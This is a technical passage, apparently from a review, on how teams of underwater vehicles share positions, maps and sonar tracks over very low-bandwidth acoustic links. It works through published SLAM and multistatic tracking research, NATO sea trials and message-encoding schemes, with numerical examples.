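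Paull and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of two vehicles that surveyed the same area on crossing tracks. The vehicles sent packets of up to 192 bytes every 10 seconds, about 30 times the data rate of a transmitter in the example team, and half the packets were lost. Without communication, position uncertainty kept growing. With communication, it grew for about 100 seconds, until the vehicles began to see the same features, and then stayed bounded, close to the level with unlimited communication. The actual error stayed within the bounds the software calculated.

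The published results cover only about 13 minutes, and the simulator supplied the features. The vehicles also started from satellite fixes. McConnell, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *DRACo-SLAM* that these fixes placed both maps in a common frame, so the software did not have to solve the difficult problem of matching features between them.

### Depth maps and scene summaries

Where the seabed has no distinct objects, vehicles can compare its shape instead. In *A Storage-Saving Quadtree-Based Multibeam Bathymetry Map Representation Method*, Cong, Ma and colleagues (2023) compressed depth maps from a ship's survey near Qingdao, China. They divided the survey into 101 pieces, each of which took about 40 seconds to collect. Their quadtree splits a map into four squares and keeps splitting until each square contains a single depth. One large square can then represent a flat area without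 losing detail from the original grid. An alternative replaces the map with a small set of representative points, from which the receiver reconstructs an approximate surface.

Cong and colleagues set a target of 5,000 bytes per map, which is what a 1,000-bit-per-second modem can send in the 40 seconds a vehicle takes to collect the next piece. The average quadtree map took up 2,571 bytes. But the target assumes that one vehicle has the channel to itself. Four vehicles taking turns would need 82 seconds to send one average map each, and a new set would be ready every 40 seconds. Cong and colleagues left testing cooperative mapping to future work. *Communication-constrained cooperative bathymetric simultaneous localisation and mapping* (2022) tested it in a simulation with field data and reports accurate positions and maps with 10% of packets lost. *Distributed Factor Graph-Based Global Consistency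 Bathymetric SLAM for USV-AUV Heterogeneous Formation* reports a 22% improvement in positioning accuracy over an older filtering method, in a simulation of one surface craft and three underwater vehicles.

Most map data is useless to a teammate that has never been to the same place. In DRACo-SLAM, each vehicle therefore broadcasts a 16-byte summary of every scene, along with the position where it recorded the scene. The summary lists how many sonar returns came from each distance, so it stays the same when the vehicle turns on the spot. A teammate compares it with summaries of its own scenes and requests the full set of sonar points only if it finds a close match. It then aligns those points with its own to calculate how the maps fit together.

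McConnell and colleagues tested this on real sonar recordings from two harbours in New York. They replayed separate runs as if several vehicles had been in the water at once, and simulated the communication. With all checks and compression in use, each vehicle's estimates of its teammates' positions were off by an average of 2.6 metres with two vehicles and 1.4 metres with three. The researchers had no independent record of the true positions, so these figures measure agreement with single-vehicle maps they had aligned by hand.

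Traffic averaged 161 bits per second with two vehicles and 1,245 with three, whereas the example team's five transmitters send about 26 bits per second in total. Some of the traffic was corrections. When a vehicle recognizes a place and adjusts its past path, its teammates keep the old positions until it sends the new ones. Without these updates, the average error rose from 1.9 to 7.3 metres with two vehicles and from 1.2 to 3.1 metres with three.

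The successor system, *DRACo-SLAM2* (Huang, McConnell and colleagues, 2025), groups sonar points into objects. A vehicle first sends a list of these objects with their positions, lengths and widths. The receiver looks for a similar arrangement on its own map and then requests the scans it needs. This made the search for matches faster, but the object list is about ten times as long as the old summary, and the full scans are the same size as before.

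| Data | Average size | 32-byte packets | Sending time at one packet per 50 s, no losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sonar image | 247,000 bytes | 7,728 | 4.5 days |
| Depth map, original grid | 17,100 bytes | 535 | 7.4 hours |
| JPEG sonar image | 9,390 bytes | 294 | 4.1 hours |
| Depth map, quadtree | 2,571 bytes | 81 | 68 minutes |
| Depth map, representative points | 1,850 bytes | 58 | 48 minutes |
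| Sonar points, DRACo-SLAM | 1,140 bytes | 36 | 30 minutes |
| Sonar points on a 25 cm grid, DRACo-SLAM | 285 bytes | 9 | 7.5 minutes |
| Object list, DRACo-SLAM2 | 169 bytes | 6 | 5 minutes |
| Scene summary, DRACo-SLAM | 16 bytes | 1 | 50 seconds |

The example team could broadcast scene summaries, single features and, occasionally, a coarse set of points. Both DRACo-SLAM papers refer to a modem that sends 62,500 bits per second over about 300 metres, so their results apply best to vehicles working close together.

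### When two rocks become one

Short descriptions are easier to confuse. Suppose vehicles 1 and 2 each know their position to a standard deviation of 10 metres, and both estimates are exactly right. Vehicle 1 records a rock, and vehicle 2 records a similar rock 30 metres further east. If they had recorded the same rock, the two positions would typically differ by about 14 metres (√(10² + 10²)). The actual difference is 2.1 times as large, so a test that rejects only differences above three standard deviations would wrongly accept the match.

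The software now attributes the 30 metres to navigation error and splits it equally. Vehicle 1's map shifts 15 metres east near the rock, and vehicle 2's shifts 15 metres west. Both vehicles are now 15 metres off, but their stated uncertainty has fallen from 10 metres to 7. The correction shrinks with distance from the rock, which distorts both maps.

With three or more vehicles, false matches can produce detectable contradictions. A rock on vehicle 1's map may match one on vehicle 2's map, which matches one on vehicle 3's map, which matches a different rock on vehicle 1's map. Vehicle 1 would then have to merge two rocks that it has recorded separately. *Distributed Multi-view Matching in Networks with Limited Communications* (2011) describes an algorithm that finds such loops and deletes matches until the contradiction disappears. The algorithm cannot detect a false match that is not part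 of a loop.

### Accepting only matches that agree

Two matches between the same pair of maps can be checked against each other. Suppose vehicle 1 has mapped rock B 200 metres east of rock A, and vehicle 2 has mapped rock Q 203 metres east of rock P. If A is P and B is Q, the two distances should agree, and dead-reckoning error could easily cause the 3-metre difference. Another match pairs rock C, 50 metres north of A, with rock R, 120 metres north of P. These distances differ by 70 metres, so either this match or the match between A and P is false, or both are.

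Mangelson, Dominic and colleagues (2018), in *Pairwise Consistent Measurement Set Maximization for Robust Multi-robot Map Merging*, turned this comparison into a general test. The software starts at a place on one map, crosses to the other map by one match, follows that map to the other match, crosses back, and returns to the start. Without errors, the movements would cancel out. It accepts the pair if

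‖(⊖z₁) ⊕ x̂ᵃ ⊕ z₂ ⊕ x̂ᵇ‖_Σ ≤ γ

where z₁ and z₂ are the matches, x̂ᵃ and x̂ᵇ are the movements along the two maps, ⊕ joins movements together, and ⊖ reverses one. The bars with Σ measure the remaining offset relative to its expected uncertainty, and γ is the limit. After testing every pair, the software keeps the largest group in which each match agrees with every other.

In 81 simulated datasets, each with 15 correct and 100 false matches, the method kept 99.7% of the correct matches and 0.1% of the false ones. Ten of the false matches in each dataset formed two groups of five that agreed among themselves, as matches between look-alike places would. Mangelson and colleagues also tried the method on data from a wheeled robot on a university campus, and it kept all ten correct matches.

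The method assumes that the correct group will become larger than the groups of look-alikes as matches accumulate. With few matches, this may not happen, and a single match can't be checked for consistency because there is no other match to compare it with. For example, if a pier has pilings every 4 metres, the software may pair each piling on one map with the next piling along on the other. These matches are consistent with each other, but all are wrong by 4 metres. Three of them would form a larger group than two correct matches elsewhere, so the method would choose the wrong alignment.

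The example team would often have only a few features to match. If each packet contained one new feature, a vehicle would receive about 36 features an hour from a given teammate. If a tenth of these lay in an area both vehicles had surveyed, it would have three or four to match, even if it recognized every one.

Three matches may also agree in pairs but be inconsistent as a group. Forsgren, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022), in *Group-k Consistent Measurement Set Maximization for Robust Outlier Detection*, note that for many types of measurement, a pair contains too little information to expose an error, so they test larger groups together. For example, the circles defined by two acoustic ranges often cross even when one range is wrong, and only a third range shows the conflict. Forsgren, Kaess and colleagues (2024), in *Group-k consistent measurement set maximization via maximum clique over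 k-uniform hypergraphs*, applied the approach to merging the maps of several robots.

Another weakness is that scans taken close together often produce the same alignment error, so several wrong matches agree with each other. To address this, Huang and colleagues introduced a check that also compares matches made with different teammates. In a simulated harbour with three vehicles, it reduced path errors from 1.6–2.4 metres to 1.2–1.4 metres. It made almost no difference when the software recalculated all the paths together instead of in two steps. The check also relies on previously accepted matches to relate the teammates' maps, so an early mistake can affect later decisions.

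The clearest evidence on real data comes from *Above and Below*, which had accurate satellite positions for comparison. McConnell and colleagues matched laser scans of piers, bridge supports and seawalls above the water with sonar scans of the same structures below it. One surface craft collected all the data in separate runs, and the researchers simulated two underwater vehicles and their communication at each of three sites. When the software matched only three sonar scans at a time and made no consistency check, mapping failed for both vehicles at two sites. With the check, mapping still failed for both vehicles at one of these sites. At the third site, adding the check caused mapping to fail for one vehicle, which had an error of 16 metres without it.

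Matching about 30 to 50 scans at a time worked much better. With the check, average errors were 2.1 to 9.4 metres, and all six vehicles did better than with single-vehicle mapping. The check reduced one vehicle's error at the bridge from 15.2 to 2.8 metres, but it increased another's in the harbour from 4.3 to 5.4 metres, probably because it rejected useful matches. *Efficient Constellation-Based Map-Merging for Semantic SLAM* (Frey, How and Steiner, 2018) describes another problem with rejecting doubtful matches. The software often records the rejected object as new, which fills the map with duplicates. The paper proposes comparing whole groups of landmarks, which are harder to confuse than single ones.

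### An area marked as searched

In mine hunting, a distorted map can hide a gap in the search. In *Cooperative Area Coverage*, Paull, Seto and Leonard start from curves that give the probability of detecting a mine at each distance to the side of the vehicle. These curves assume that the vehicle's position is known. When the vehicle drifts, the planned, estimated and actual coverage can differ drastically. They call this unacceptable for people deciding whether to send personnel or valuable equipment through the area.

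One method divides the seabed into cells and accounts for uncertainty in the vehicle's position when it calculates how well each cell has been searched. When an acoustic range measurement reduces that uncertainty, the vehicle can space its lanes more widely. In a simulation with two vehicles, this shortened each path by about 17%. The method depends on an accurate estimate of the uncertainty. A false match wrongly lowers the estimate, and the software may then space the lanes too widely.

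Suppose the sonar reliably detects mines up to 50 metres away on each side, and the lanes are 90 metres apart, so neighbouring searches overlap by 10 metres. Vehicle 3 searches its lane correctly. Vehicle 4 takes the next lane to the east, but a false match has shifted its position estimate 30 metres west. It steers until the estimate lies on the planned lane, which puts the vehicle 30 metres too far east. This leaves a 20-metre-wide strip between the two searched bands that neither sonar has covered. Along a one-kilometre lane, the strip has an area of two hectares, all marked as searched.

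The mark fits easily into a packet because it needs only the lane's endpoints and width. The sonar images stay on board, so the supervisor cannot check the mark against them until the vehicle surfaces. Meanwhile, software that assigns search areas will send the vehicles elsewhere, and the supervisor may approve a ship's route across the lane.

If vehicle 4 later rejects the false match and recalculates its path, it can find the gap, but it then has to withdraw a mark that the others already have. One broadcast of the withdrawal has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching all three teammates and the relay. If the relay misses it, the supervisor's chart still shows the strip as searched, even though vehicle 4 has evidence that it was not.

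## How several vehicles track a submarine together

Vehicles that track a submarine together have to share its speed and direction as well as its position, often before they know that it is a submarine. In the example team, a teammate's latest report is 75 seconds old on average, and a submarine at 5 m/s (about 10 knots) moves 375 metres in that time. A report about a stationary object, such as a rock, is still useful hours later.

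Detecting a target means determining that a sound or an echo comes from an object and not from noise. Tracking means estimating the object's position and motion over time, and identifying means determining what the object is. A team can reliably detect a shipwreck and accurately track it without identifying it. Most published results concern tracking.

### From a ping to two possible positions

In active sonar, a source sends out a pulse of sound, called a ping, and receivers listen for its echo. In a multistatic network, the sources and receivers are on different craft. A ship can tow a powerful source while small vehicles only listen, which saves their batteries and does not give away their positions.

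Suppose the source is 3 km west of a reference point and vehicle 1 is 3 km east of it. Vehicle 1 knows when and where the ping started, and it receives an echo 6.67 seconds later. At 1,500 m/s, the sound has travelled 10 km from the source to the target and on to the vehicle. All the points for which these two distances add up to 10 km lie on an ellipse around the source and the vehicle. With x and y as the distances east and north of the reference point in kilometres,

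x²/5² + y²/4² = 1

The vehicle tows a line of hydrophones to find where on the ellipse the target is. Sound reaches one end of the line before the other, and the delay gives the angle between the line and the incoming sound. But a straight line of hydrophones records the same delays whether the sound comes from the left or the right. If the line points at the source and the measured angle is 53 degrees, the target is either 4 km north or 4 km south of the reference point.

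Vehicle 2 is 3 km east and 4 km north of the reference point, heading north. It receives its echo after 5.33 seconds, so the path was 8 km long, and the sound arrived at right angles to its hydrophones. The target is therefore on the vehicle's ellipse, either 3 km due west of the vehicle or about 430 metres due east. The western position matches vehicle 1's northern position, and no other pair of positions agrees.

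This works because the vehicles' false positions are in different places. If vehicle 2 had been on the line between the source and vehicle 1, with its hydrophones pointing the same way, both vehicles would have had the same false position to the south. A single vehicle can also identify the true position by turning, since only the false position then moves.

Real measurements are less precise. In the NATO trial described below, the software assumed that bearing errors had a standard deviation of 7 degrees, which is about 600 metres at 5 km. The bending of sound that distorts ranges between vehicles can also bias ranges calculated from echoes, according to the University of Liverpool's *Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture filtering with an active sonar using BELLHOP simulation*.

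### From contacts to tracks

The vehicle's software records a contact when the received sound stands out from the background by more than a set threshold. A high threshold misses faint targets, and a low one produces many false contacts. *Track-before-detect* methods avoid this trade-off by looking for a moving target in the raw sound. *Broadband Passive Sonar Track-Before-Detect Using Raw Acoustic Data* (2024) reports a test on real data in which such a method increased the detection range from 250 to 390 metres. Raw sound is far too much data to send over an acoustic link, so each vehicle would have to run the method on sound from its own hydrophones.

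*Benchmark Analysis of NURC Multistatic Tracking Capability* (Gerad, Coraluppi and colleagues, 2006) describes how software at NATO's undersea research centre in La Spezia turned contacts into tracks. In the simplest version, each new contact starts a provisional track. The software predicts where the target should be at the next ping and searches around that point, covering a larger area when the prediction is less certain. If it finds several contacts there, it takes the one that fits best. It confirms the track after a fixed number of contacts and drops it after a fixed number of pings without one. A more advanced version, the multi-hypothesis tracker, keeps several possible assignments of contacts to tracks open for a few pings, then chooses the set that best explains all the contacts.

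Gerad and colleagues tested the simple version on three hours of simulated data from two sources and two receivers. The four source–receiver pairs produced 40 contacts a minute, nearly all false.

| Contacts in a row needed to confirm a track | Share of time with a track on the target | False tracks per hour | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 54 | 934 m |
| 4 | 74% | 8.3 | 356 m |
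| 5 | 58% | 1.3 | 447 m |
| 6 | 58% | 0 | 439 m |

One of the four pairs did nearly as well alone as the pairs did combined, with a track on the target 67% of the time and two false tracks per hour. Another never exceeded 57%, even at a setting that gave 56 false tracks per hour. Combining the pairs helps partly because nobody knows beforehand which pair will have the best view of the target.

### Listening without a ping

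Passive sonar picks up the noise the target makes. The vehicles don't send a ping, so the target gets no warning. But without a ping they have no travel time to measure, and each vehicle gets only a bearing. To a stationary listener, a target 2 km away moving at 2 m/s can produce the same bearings as one 4 km away moving at 4 m/s on a parallel course. A single vehicle has to manoeuvre to tell them apart.

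Two vehicles can locate a submarine immediately from the point where their bearings cross, with an accuracy that depends on how far apart they are. For example, consider a submarine 4 km north of the midpoint between the vehicles, with a standard deviation of one degree in each bearing. If the vehicles are 2 km apart, the bearings cross at a narrow angle, and the uncertainty is about 50 metres east–west and 210 metres north–south. If they are 8 km apart, the bearings cross at a right angle, and the uncertainty is about 100 metres in both directions. The wider spacing gives a more accurate position overall but makes the acoustic link between the vehicles worse.

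With two targets, bearings from two vehicles can cross in four places, two of which are false. Bearings from a third vehicle usually show which two. The vehicles also measure at different times, and each has to wait for its time slot to send a bearing, so the software has to allow for the target's movement in the meantime.

Otnes, Zetterberg and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed fusion in underwater sensor networks*, tested three ways for a node to combine its own bearing with one it receives. The simplest treats the uncertainty around the point where the two bearings cross as an oval (Gaussian) and passes it to an ordinary tracking filter. The other two use particle filters, which represent the target by a cloud of possible positions, and one of these sends an approximation instead of the cloud. They used simulated data and recordings from seabed nodes in the Stockholm Archipelago.

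### Contacts, tracks or probabilities

A vehicle can send its teammates its contacts, its finished tracks, or a full probability distribution for where the target might be. The table gives approximate sizes for the example team, assuming that a contact takes 6 bytes (time, echo delay, bearing and strength) and that each contact packet uses 8 bytes for the vehicle's own position and heading. A track uses two bytes for each of its two position and two velocity values, ten bytes for their uncertainties, and four for its time, number and quality.

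| What one vehicle sends | Size | 32-byte packets | Sending time without losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 contacts | 32 bytes | 1 | 50 seconds |
| 200 contacts from one ping | 1,200 bytes plus vehicle positions | 50 | 42 minutes |
| One track | 22 bytes | 1 | 50 seconds |
| Distribution with two possible positions | 42 bytes | 2 | 100 seconds |
| Distribution as 250 particles | 2,000 bytes | 63 | 53 minutes |
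| Distribution as 1,000 particles | 8,000 bytes | 250 | 3.5 hours |

Tracks tolerate packet loss better than contacts or distributions do. Each new track packet includes the effect of all earlier contacts, so a teammate that misses three packets can catch up from the fourth. If a contact packet is lost, the teammate never receives that contact unless the sender repeats it. A distribution split over 63 packets would almost never arrive complete without repeats.

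A track can't hold all of a vehicle's information about the target, however. In the example with the ellipse, vehicle 1 alone can only narrow the target's position to two points 8 km apart. If its software averages them into one track, the track's centre is on the reference point, where the target cannot be. Sending both positions takes a second packet, and there is a one-in-four chance that both packets arrive. If they do, vehicle 2 can rule out the wrong position.

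Fusing contacts is most useful in noisy water. Gerad and colleagues compared this with fusing tracks in a sea trial with the Netherlands, in which two ships each had a source and a receiver. With about 5 contacts per ping for each source-receiver pair, fusing tracks held the target better than fusing contacts but produced more false tracks. In another run, with about 200 contacts per ping, a central tracker that received every contact held the target. The trackers that each used only one pair lost it, so fusing their tracks would have failed too.

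The ships exchanged those contacts by radio. The example team would need 42 minutes to send what one receiver collected from a single ping, so it cannot use contact fusion in the waters where that method has the clearest advantage. The practical compromise is to send tracks and a few selected contacts, and the benefit then depends on how well the vehicle selects them.

In *A distributed motion planning approach to cooperative underwater acoustic source tracking*, Tiranti, Wanderlingh and colleagues prefer to share measurements when vehicles only have bearings. To form its own track before sharing, a vehicle has to spend time and energy manoeuvring, whereas a teammate's bearing can supply the missing information immediately. A bearing also takes only a few bytes.

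### Deciding whether two tracks are the same target

When a track arrives, the software moves it forward to the present time and compares it with its own. A common test is

d² = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ (P₁ + P₂)⁻¹ (x₁ − x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the estimated positions and P₁ and P₂ their covariances. The result is the squared distance between the tracks relative to their uncertainty. For positions in two dimensions, a limit of 9.2 wrongly separates about 1% of tracks that belong to the same target.

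Suppose two tracks are 500 metres apart and each has a standard deviation of 200 metres in every direction. Then d² is 500² / (200² + 200²), or 3.1, and the software merges them, even if one is a submarine and the other a wreck. If the submarine moves directly away from the wreck at 3 m/s, after five minutes the distance is 1,400 metres and d² is 24.5. That is enough to separate the two, provided the software has kept the original tracks. Including velocity in the test can show sooner that they are different objects.

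The opposite mistake, counting one submarine as two, often results from a navigation error. If vehicle 2's estimate of its own position is a kilometre off and its software does not account for the error, its track of the same submarine gives a d² of 12.5, and the team counts a second submarine.

The test also assumes that the two tracks have independent errors. If both include the same contact, they share some error, which cancels out when the software subtracts one position from the other. The tracks should then be closer together than the formula predicts, so the test is too lenient. Merging the tracks would also count the shared contact twice unless the software uses a cautious rule such as covariance intersection. For this problem, Liggins, Chong and colleagues introduced the information graph, a diagram of information flow between nodes that shows which evidence two estimates share.

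### How one false contact becomes the team's track

Suppose vehicle 1 picks up a random false contact and broadcasts it at once. At the next ping, its three teammates search within 1 km of the reported position. Each teammate also has ten false contacts, spread evenly over an area of 10 by 10 km, and the chance that at least one of them falls inside its search circle is 27%. If all three teammates receive the broadcast, the chance that at least one wrongly confirms the contact is 61%. If half of all packets are lost, the chance is 35%.

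Vehicle 2 now has two unrelated false contacts, which together imply a speed and a course, and it broadcasts them as a track. Vehicle 3 has detected nothing, but adopts the track and includes it in its next report. Vehicle 1 receives both reports and counts three vehicles as supporting the track. The software should delete a track after several pings without a contact, but if it treats each incoming report as an update, the vehicles can prevent the deletion by repeating the track to each other.

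Vehicle 1 can filter out most false contacts by waiting before its first broadcast. If it needs three more contacts from its own hydrophones, in searches of the same size, only about 2% of false contacts pass (0.27³). With ten false contacts a minute, that is still about 12 false tracks an hour for each vehicle, and a real submarine moves 900 metres during the three-minute wait. The vehicles can also number their contacts and send the numbers with the track. Vehicle 1 could then detect that all three reports rest on the same two contacts, but each number takes up space in the packet.

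Neither safeguard works against a wreck, which returns a real echo to every vehicle at every ping. Gerad and colleagues expect their software to form tracks on wrecks and on fixed features of the seabed. They suggest removing these tracks afterwards based on their speed, along with any that move too fast or change course too erratically to be a submarine. This is a first step towards identification, but it would also remove a submarine lying still on the bottom.

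A false track matters most to the supervisor when it triggers an approval. If the approval lets vehicles leave their search lanes for any target that two vehicles have reported, the team in this example has met that condition. It can then follow the false track and leave a search area uncovered without breaking any rule.

### NATO's sea trials

The La Spezia centre, now the Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE), has published more on such teams than any navy. Hamilton, Hughes and LePage (2011) describe an underwater vehicle for active anti-submarine warfare that they tested at sea in the summer of 2010. In the simulations in *Cognitive multistatic AUV networks* (Braca, Goldhahn and colleagues, 2014), vehicles planned their own paths using the full probability distribution of the target.

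According to Marine Technology News' *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2017), CMRE had tested its network against submarines since 2011 and taken it to the NATO exercises Proud Manta in 2012 and 2013 and Dynamic Mongoose in 2015. CMRE wanted its vehicles to evaluate what they heard and alert operators in a command centre, but it did not disclose how often the alerts were right or how much of the data fusion the vehicles did themselves. It also lists demonstrations at Dynamic Mongoose 2017 and Dynamic Manta 2020. These exercises show that the equipment could operate alongside warships, but they provide no public measure of how well it tracked submarines.

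The best published measurements come from a trial off Piombino, Italy, in November 2018. Brambilla, Gaglione and colleagues used data from the trial in *Cooperative Localization and Multitarget Tracking in Agent Networks with the Sum-Product Algorithm* (2021). The network had six agents: a towed sonar source, two fixed modems at the same place, a wave-powered surface craft, and two underwater vehicles, Groucho and Harpo. Only the underwater vehicles, which each towed a line of hydrophones, measured echoes from the target. The target was CMRE's research ship Leonardo, whose satellite positions served as the true track.

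The software calculated the positions of the vehicles and the target together. Each vehicle's echoes gave two possible positions because of the left–right ambiguity, so the software had to resolve this ambiguity as well as reject false contacts. Brambilla and colleagues compared this joint method with one that first estimated the vehicles' positions and then tracked the target.

| Average over the trial | Joint method | Separate method |
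|---|---|---|
| Target position error | 285 m | 268 m |
| Groucho's position error | 76 m | 117 m |
| Harpo's position error | 74 m | 80 m |
| Combined score for position errors, missed targets and false targets | 348 m | 405 m |

The target error reached 770 metres with the joint method and 842 metres with the separate one, peaking when the ship or the vehicles turned. These errors were measured on the track that was consistently closest to the ship, so they exclude false tracks. The joint method also did better on the combined score, which includes false tracks. An echo from the target thus helped to locate the vehicles, though by the same logic a false target could shift their estimated positions in the wrong direction.

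Brambilla and colleagues did all the fusion in one central calculation, which they ran repeatedly on the recorded data. They left fusion by the vehicles themselves for future work. The network was built to send its data to a command centre, but the published tracks show what operators could have seen with this software, not what they saw during the trial. The trial therefore measures how accurately two vehicles' echoes can locate one known surface ship. It doesn't test identification or agreement between vehicles over a lossy link.

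CMRE tested passive tracking in Portugal in September 2022, during the REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger exercises. Soldi, Ferri and colleagues (2024), in *Passive Multi-Sensor Fusion for Tracking Underwater Targets*, combined bearings from two seabed nodes and two underwater vehicles. Their filter keeps many weighted hypotheses about the number of targets and which bearing belongs to which target, and gives each target a lasting label. They report that it fused the bearings effectively and allowed near real-time monitoring of large areas. Their summary gives no position errors and does not specify whether the filter ran on a vehicle or in a command centre, or what operators saw on their screens.

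CMRE's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) describes two later trials. In June 2023, the centre placed nodes on the seabed off Bear Island, in the Arctic, to study how well signals at separate sensors match as the target's distance and the water conditions change. In October, it tested a network of moving and fixed passive robots off Elba, with more nodes than in its earlier trials. The robots chose their actions with behaviour trees, which arrange conditions and actions in branches that the software keeps rechecking. The trees replaced a fixed list of states and the permitted changes between them. The October trial thus moved more of the cooperation onto the robots, a change that cannot be tested with the 2018 data.

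### Research and naval programmes in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has concentrated on where the vehicles should go and which other vehicles they should share data with. *A Comprehensive Survey on Underwater Acoustic Target Positioning and Tracking* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 180 publications from 2016 to 2025 and still lists processing faint signals and sharing data among the main bottlenecks.

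Tiranti and colleagues simulated three vehicles that plan their paths in turn, using the time slots of their acoustic network. Each vehicle considers the angle at which the bearings will cross, its distance from the target and the quality of its links to the others. It also uses the latest plans received from its teammates, so if a packet is lost, it relies on an old plan. *Consensus Tracking of an Underwater Vehicle Using Weighted Harmonic Mean Density* (2025) describes trackers that share finished tracks instead of plans. Stationary listening buoys measure bearings, several trackers each cover part of the area, and neighbouring trackers fuse their tracks into a common one. The trackers communicate by wireless links and the method assumes that currents do not move the buoys, so it avoids two of the main difficulties that submerged teams face. *Task-Semantic Graph-Driven Distributed Agent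 Networking for Underwater Target Tracking* (2026) proposes that vehicles cooperate based on how useful their information is for the task, not only on who is nearby.

Most of the naval news from 2026 consists of company statements. *World's first Acoustic Picket Line at REPMUS26* (Naval News, September 2026) is a press release from the British company Oshen, which was testing six robotic sailboats against live targets for the first time. Each boat is 1.2 metres long and carries one hydrophone. Oshen said that several boats together could locate a target, not just give its bearing. The exercise was still under way, and the release included no detection rates or position errors. The boats stay on the surface, where they can use radio, and their readings go to a central database.

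*Thales details evolving uncrewed ASW technologies* (Willett, 2026) reports that Thales is adapting sonars from crewed ships and helicopters for uncrewed craft. A Thales manager described the basic problem of anti-submarine warfare as "presence and persistence", which is a reason to use many sensors but doesn't show how well they track. *Ultra Maritime tests autonomous technology for counter-UUV and ASW* (Naval Today, 2026) covers another company's test, against both submarines and uncrewed underwater vehicles. Navies have also run tests, including the Lanternfish surveillance exercise that Naval Today reported in July.

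Uncrewed craft are also starting to carry weapons. *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the Royal Navy's 12-metre uncrewed submarine Excalibur launched a 1.7-tonne American Mk 48 exercise torpedo. Someone would have to identify the target before anyone could authorize a real shot, and none of the published trials measured how reliably a team of underwater vehicles can do that.

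## Choosing what to transmit and when

Positions, map features, contacts and tracks all have to share the same packet. A vehicle in the example team can send 32 bytes every 50 seconds, so it has to leave useful messages out of each time slot. Schneider and Schmidt, in *Goby-Acomms version 2*, write that the vehicles and the human operator would ideally have all the network's data, but that the acoustic link can carry only a minuscule part of it.

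### Fitting messages into 32 bytes

Most software stores a number in 32 or 64 bits, whatever the number stands for. Schneider and Schmidt (2010), in *The Dynamic Compact Control Language*, introduced a more economical encoding for acoustic links, known as DCCL. The designer states the lowest value, highest value and step size of each field, and the field then needs

bits = log₂((highest − lowest) / step + 1), rounded up

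The salinity of seawater, for example, lies between 25 and 40 parts per thousand. In steps of 0.01, that range has 1,501 values, so each reading takes 11 bits.

The table applies this to a vehicle in the example team that works in a square of 10 by 10 km.

| Field | Range and step | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Message type | up to 128 types | 8 |
| Sender | 5 transmitters | 3 |
| Time | seconds since midnight | 17 |
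| Position east and north | 0–10,000 m, 1 m | 28 |
| Depth | 0–200 m, 1 m | 8 |
| Heading | 0–359°, 1° | 9 |
| Speed | 0–3 m/s, 0.1 m/s | 5 |
| Position uncertainty | 0–255 m, 1 m | 8 |
| **Vehicle status** | | **86** |
| Contact: position, age (0–511 s), confidence (5% steps) | | 42 |
| **Status and four contacts** | | **254** |

The packet holds 256 bits, so the status and four contacts just fit. With a 32-bit number in every field, the status alone would take 288 bits.

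Designers can shorten messages further if they know which values are likely. Schneider and Schmidt encoded 24,420 positions that a vehicle had recorded in the Tyrrhenian Sea. A coder that adapted to the data used about 9 bits for a three-dimensional position, half as many as the default method. The transmissions were hypothetical, however. The sender and receiver must also keep the same model, which is harder when packets are lost.

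The software that Cosimo and colleagues tested off La Spezia uses another format, CBOR, which stores each value in one of several standard sizes and needs no agreed ranges. This is more convenient, but a number like 0.4367 can take nine bytes (72 bits). DCCL would need 14 bits for it, given a range of 0 to 1 and four decimal places.

DCCL can keep messages short because vehicles agree on the message definitions before the dive. *Unified Command and Control for Heterogeneous Marine Sensing Networks* (Schneider and Schmidt, 2010), which covers trials in 2008 and 2009, warns that vehicles with inconsistent definitions may fail to decode each other's packets. The definitions also limit what a supervisor can learn. A vehicle that drifts out of the 10 km square cannot encode its position, and one that leaves its lane for a reason missing from the definitions cannot report why.

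### Sending when a prediction fails

A teammate that has received a vehicle's position, heading and speed can predict where it will be. In event-triggered sending, the vehicle runs the same prediction and transmits only when

‖x − x̂‖ > δ

where x is its own estimate of its position, x̂ is the position its teammates would predict and δ is the largest error they can tolerate.

Suppose vehicle 1 reports that it is heading north at 1.5 m/s, then turns east. Its teammates still predict that it is moving north, so the error in their estimate of its position grows by 2.1 metres per second. If the error limit is 100 metres, the vehicle has to send a new status 47 seconds after the turn. On a straight lane one kilometre long, it could omit the status for 11 minutes and use most of those 86 bits for other messages.

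Lost packets complicate the rule, because the vehicle can't tell which prediction its teammates are using. A single broadcast has only a 1 in 8 chance of reaching all three. The chance that all three have received the update rises to 67% after three broadcasts and 91% after five, so the vehicle has to repeat the update or wait for acknowledgements. Navigation can also become less accurate, because teammates that measure their range to vehicle 1 need its position at that moment, and the prediction may be 100 metres off.

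Event-triggered sending also makes silence ambiguous, because silence may mean that everything is going to plan. When a vehicle instead sends in every cycle, a teammate will miss ten packets in a row only about once in a thousand times, so a long silence suggests a fault or a bad link. *Adaptable Underwater Networks* (2020) describes a scheme by Rahmati and colleagues that partly resolves the ambiguity. The vehicle stays silent while its measurements match predictions, but confirms its arrival at each checkpoint. If something unexpected happens, it sends a priority packet to the control centre, which decides whether to change the mission. The interval between confirmations has to be shorter than any abort timer, since vehicles in naval missions usually return to a safe point after a set time without communication.

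Event-triggered sending cannot reveal an error that the vehicle doesn't detect. If its position estimate is 200 metres off but matches the prediction, the vehicle sends nothing.

### Sending what helps most per bit

A large prediction error is not always important. If vehicle 1 is 150 metres from its predicted position but no teammate is nearby, a new contact may be a better use of the packet. Value-of-information sending compares messages by how much they should improve the receivers' decisions:

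V(m) = Σ pᵣ (1 − hᵣ) Gᵣ(m)

For each receiver r, p is the chance that the packet arrives, h is the chance that the receiver already has message m, and G is the expected gain if it learns m. The vehicle divides each message's value V by its length, ranks the messages by the result, and fills the packet starting with the highest-ranked message.

Suppose vehicle 2 has 170 bits left after its status, and measures a message's gain in minutes of vehicle time saved. Each message below matters to one teammate, which has not yet received it. The gains are assumed values.

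| Message | Bits | Gain if received | Expected value | Value per 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New contact near vehicle 3's lane | 42 | 3 min | 1.5 min | 3.6 |
| Lane already searched (endpoints and width) | 63 | 4 min | 2 min | 3.2 |
| Next two waypoints and arrival time | 65 | 2 min | 1 min | 1.5 |
| Report to the supervisor on why vehicle 2 left its lane | 51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

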